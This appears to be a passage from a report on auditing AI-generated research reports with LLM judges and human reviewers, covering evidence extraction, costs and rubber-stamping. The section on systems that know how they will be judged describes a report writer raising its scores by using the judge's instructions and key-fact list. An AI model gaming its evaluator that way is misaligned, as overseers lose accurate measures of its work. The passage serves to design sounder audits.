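A judge can also give the right verdict without finding the right evidence. Saha and colleagues gave models articles that people had judged relevant and asked them to copy out the relevant parts. In the most accurate setting on the 2009 collection, the human assessor had highlighted about 62% of the text that GPT-4.1 mini copied, and the model found about 72% of all the highlighted text. Llama 3.1 8B often copied more than half of the article instead of selecting the relevant parts.

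The models did worse when the relevant text was a small part of a long article or was spread across several places. An auditor faces both difficulties, for example when a change in counting rules appears in one line of an appendix. The study doesn't show how often a correct verdict had a bad reason, because the models extracted text from every relevant article, including those they might have rejected. People might also disagree about exactly what to highlight. Still, an auditor can easily ask the judge to quote the passage behind each verdict, have software confirm that the quotation exists, and have a person read a sample.

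### Systems that know how they will be judged

An assistant can score well because its developers know how the judge works. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect with a report writer called Crucible. The team tested it on 19 questions for which people had written the key facts, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. When Crucible used the judge's own instructions to discard poorly supported sentences, its citation score rose by 18% to 20%. When it also had the list of key facts, it could score between 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1 on every measure.

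At TREC 2025, an AI judge scored versions of the system at 0.97 to 0.99 for citations. In another part of the evaluation, human assessors scored the team's entries at 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks and scoring rules differed, so the judge may not account for the whole gap. Some of the improvement may also have been real, since one team member found the filtered report's citations more faithful.

This can happen without any intention to cheat. If the auditor's judge uses the same model and similar instructions as the assistant's own reviewer agent, it will probably pass every claim the reviewer left in. If the two always agreed, the judge would find no faults in the finished report, even if it had caught 80% of planted faults. The auditor should therefore keep the judge's instructions and the list of key facts private, and choose a judge from a different model family than the assistant.

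Using a judge from a different model family reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. When Thakur and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 405B the pairs on which GPT-4o and the human assessors disagreed, it tended to side with GPT-4o. For the pairs judged from scratch, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. Suppose an auditor uses two judges, each with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and follows up any claim that either flags. If the judges' mistakes were independent, the pair would catch 96% of the faults and wrongly flag 19% of the sound claims. If they miss the same faults, the second judge adds little, so the auditor should run the planted test on the pair together.

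### Dividing the work between people and AI

Systematic reviews traditionally guard against error by having two people judge everything independently and a third settle any disputes. For the 80 hand-checked claims in the first report, the second reading would take another 20 hours. The third reviewer would need about an hour and a half, because the first two disagreed on only six claims. This method catches careless mistakes well, but the third reviewer never sees a fault that both of the others missed.

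A person who reviews the AI judge's verdicts may simply agree with them. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calls this rubber-stamping, and Soboroff also warns that people tend to trust a computer more than they should. This tendency may partly explain why agreement was higher among Thakur and colleagues' assessors who saw GPT-4o's labels, although those assessors also had different topics. Reviewers should therefore record their own verdict before they see the judge's.

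Here is how the options compare for the second invented report, at 15 minutes a claim:

| Who checks the 120 claims | Human hours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | None, apart from testing the judge | The estimate depends on planted faults being like natural ones |
| One person, who sees the judge's verdicts | Up to 30 | The person may simply agree with the judge |
| AI judge, then a person who reads the 26 flagged claims and a random half of the other 94 | About 18 | Some faults may remain in the unread half |
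| Two people independently, with a third for disputes | More than 60 | Both may make the same mistake |

The third option is probably the best use of effort. Suppose the person confirms 16 of the 26 flagged claims as faulty and finds 2 faults among the 47 unflagged claims in the sample. The estimated total is 16 + 4, or 20, with a 95% range of 18 to 27. This is far narrower than the range of 4 to 36 from the judge alone. The estimate doesn't rely on the planted faults, but it does assume that the person's verdicts are right. The auditor should shuffle the flagged and unflagged claims together so that the person doesn't know which are which.

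Dietz proposes dividing the work by type of decision instead. People decide which facts a good answer must contain, and the AI judge only looks for those facts in each answer. In Dietz's prototype, an expert highlights important text or writes a short note, and a language model turns it into a standard question. The software then shows which answers would match, so the expert can correct a question that is too broad or too narrow. The paper doesn't test whether the tool makes evaluations more accurate. The experts also work from the systems' answers instead of the source documents, so they could overlook a fact that every system left out.

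The auditor should also test the reviewers, however the work is divided. To find reviewers who judge a source by its title, the auditor can plant claims that cite a document on the right topic that doesn't support them. A log of the files each reviewer opened will help explain the result. To measure rubber-stamping, the auditor can attach wrong AI verdicts to some claims and count how many the reviewer corrects. A second reviewer should judge the same claims without seeing any verdicts, because otherwise the auditor can't tell whether the first reviewer was too trusting or the claims were difficult.
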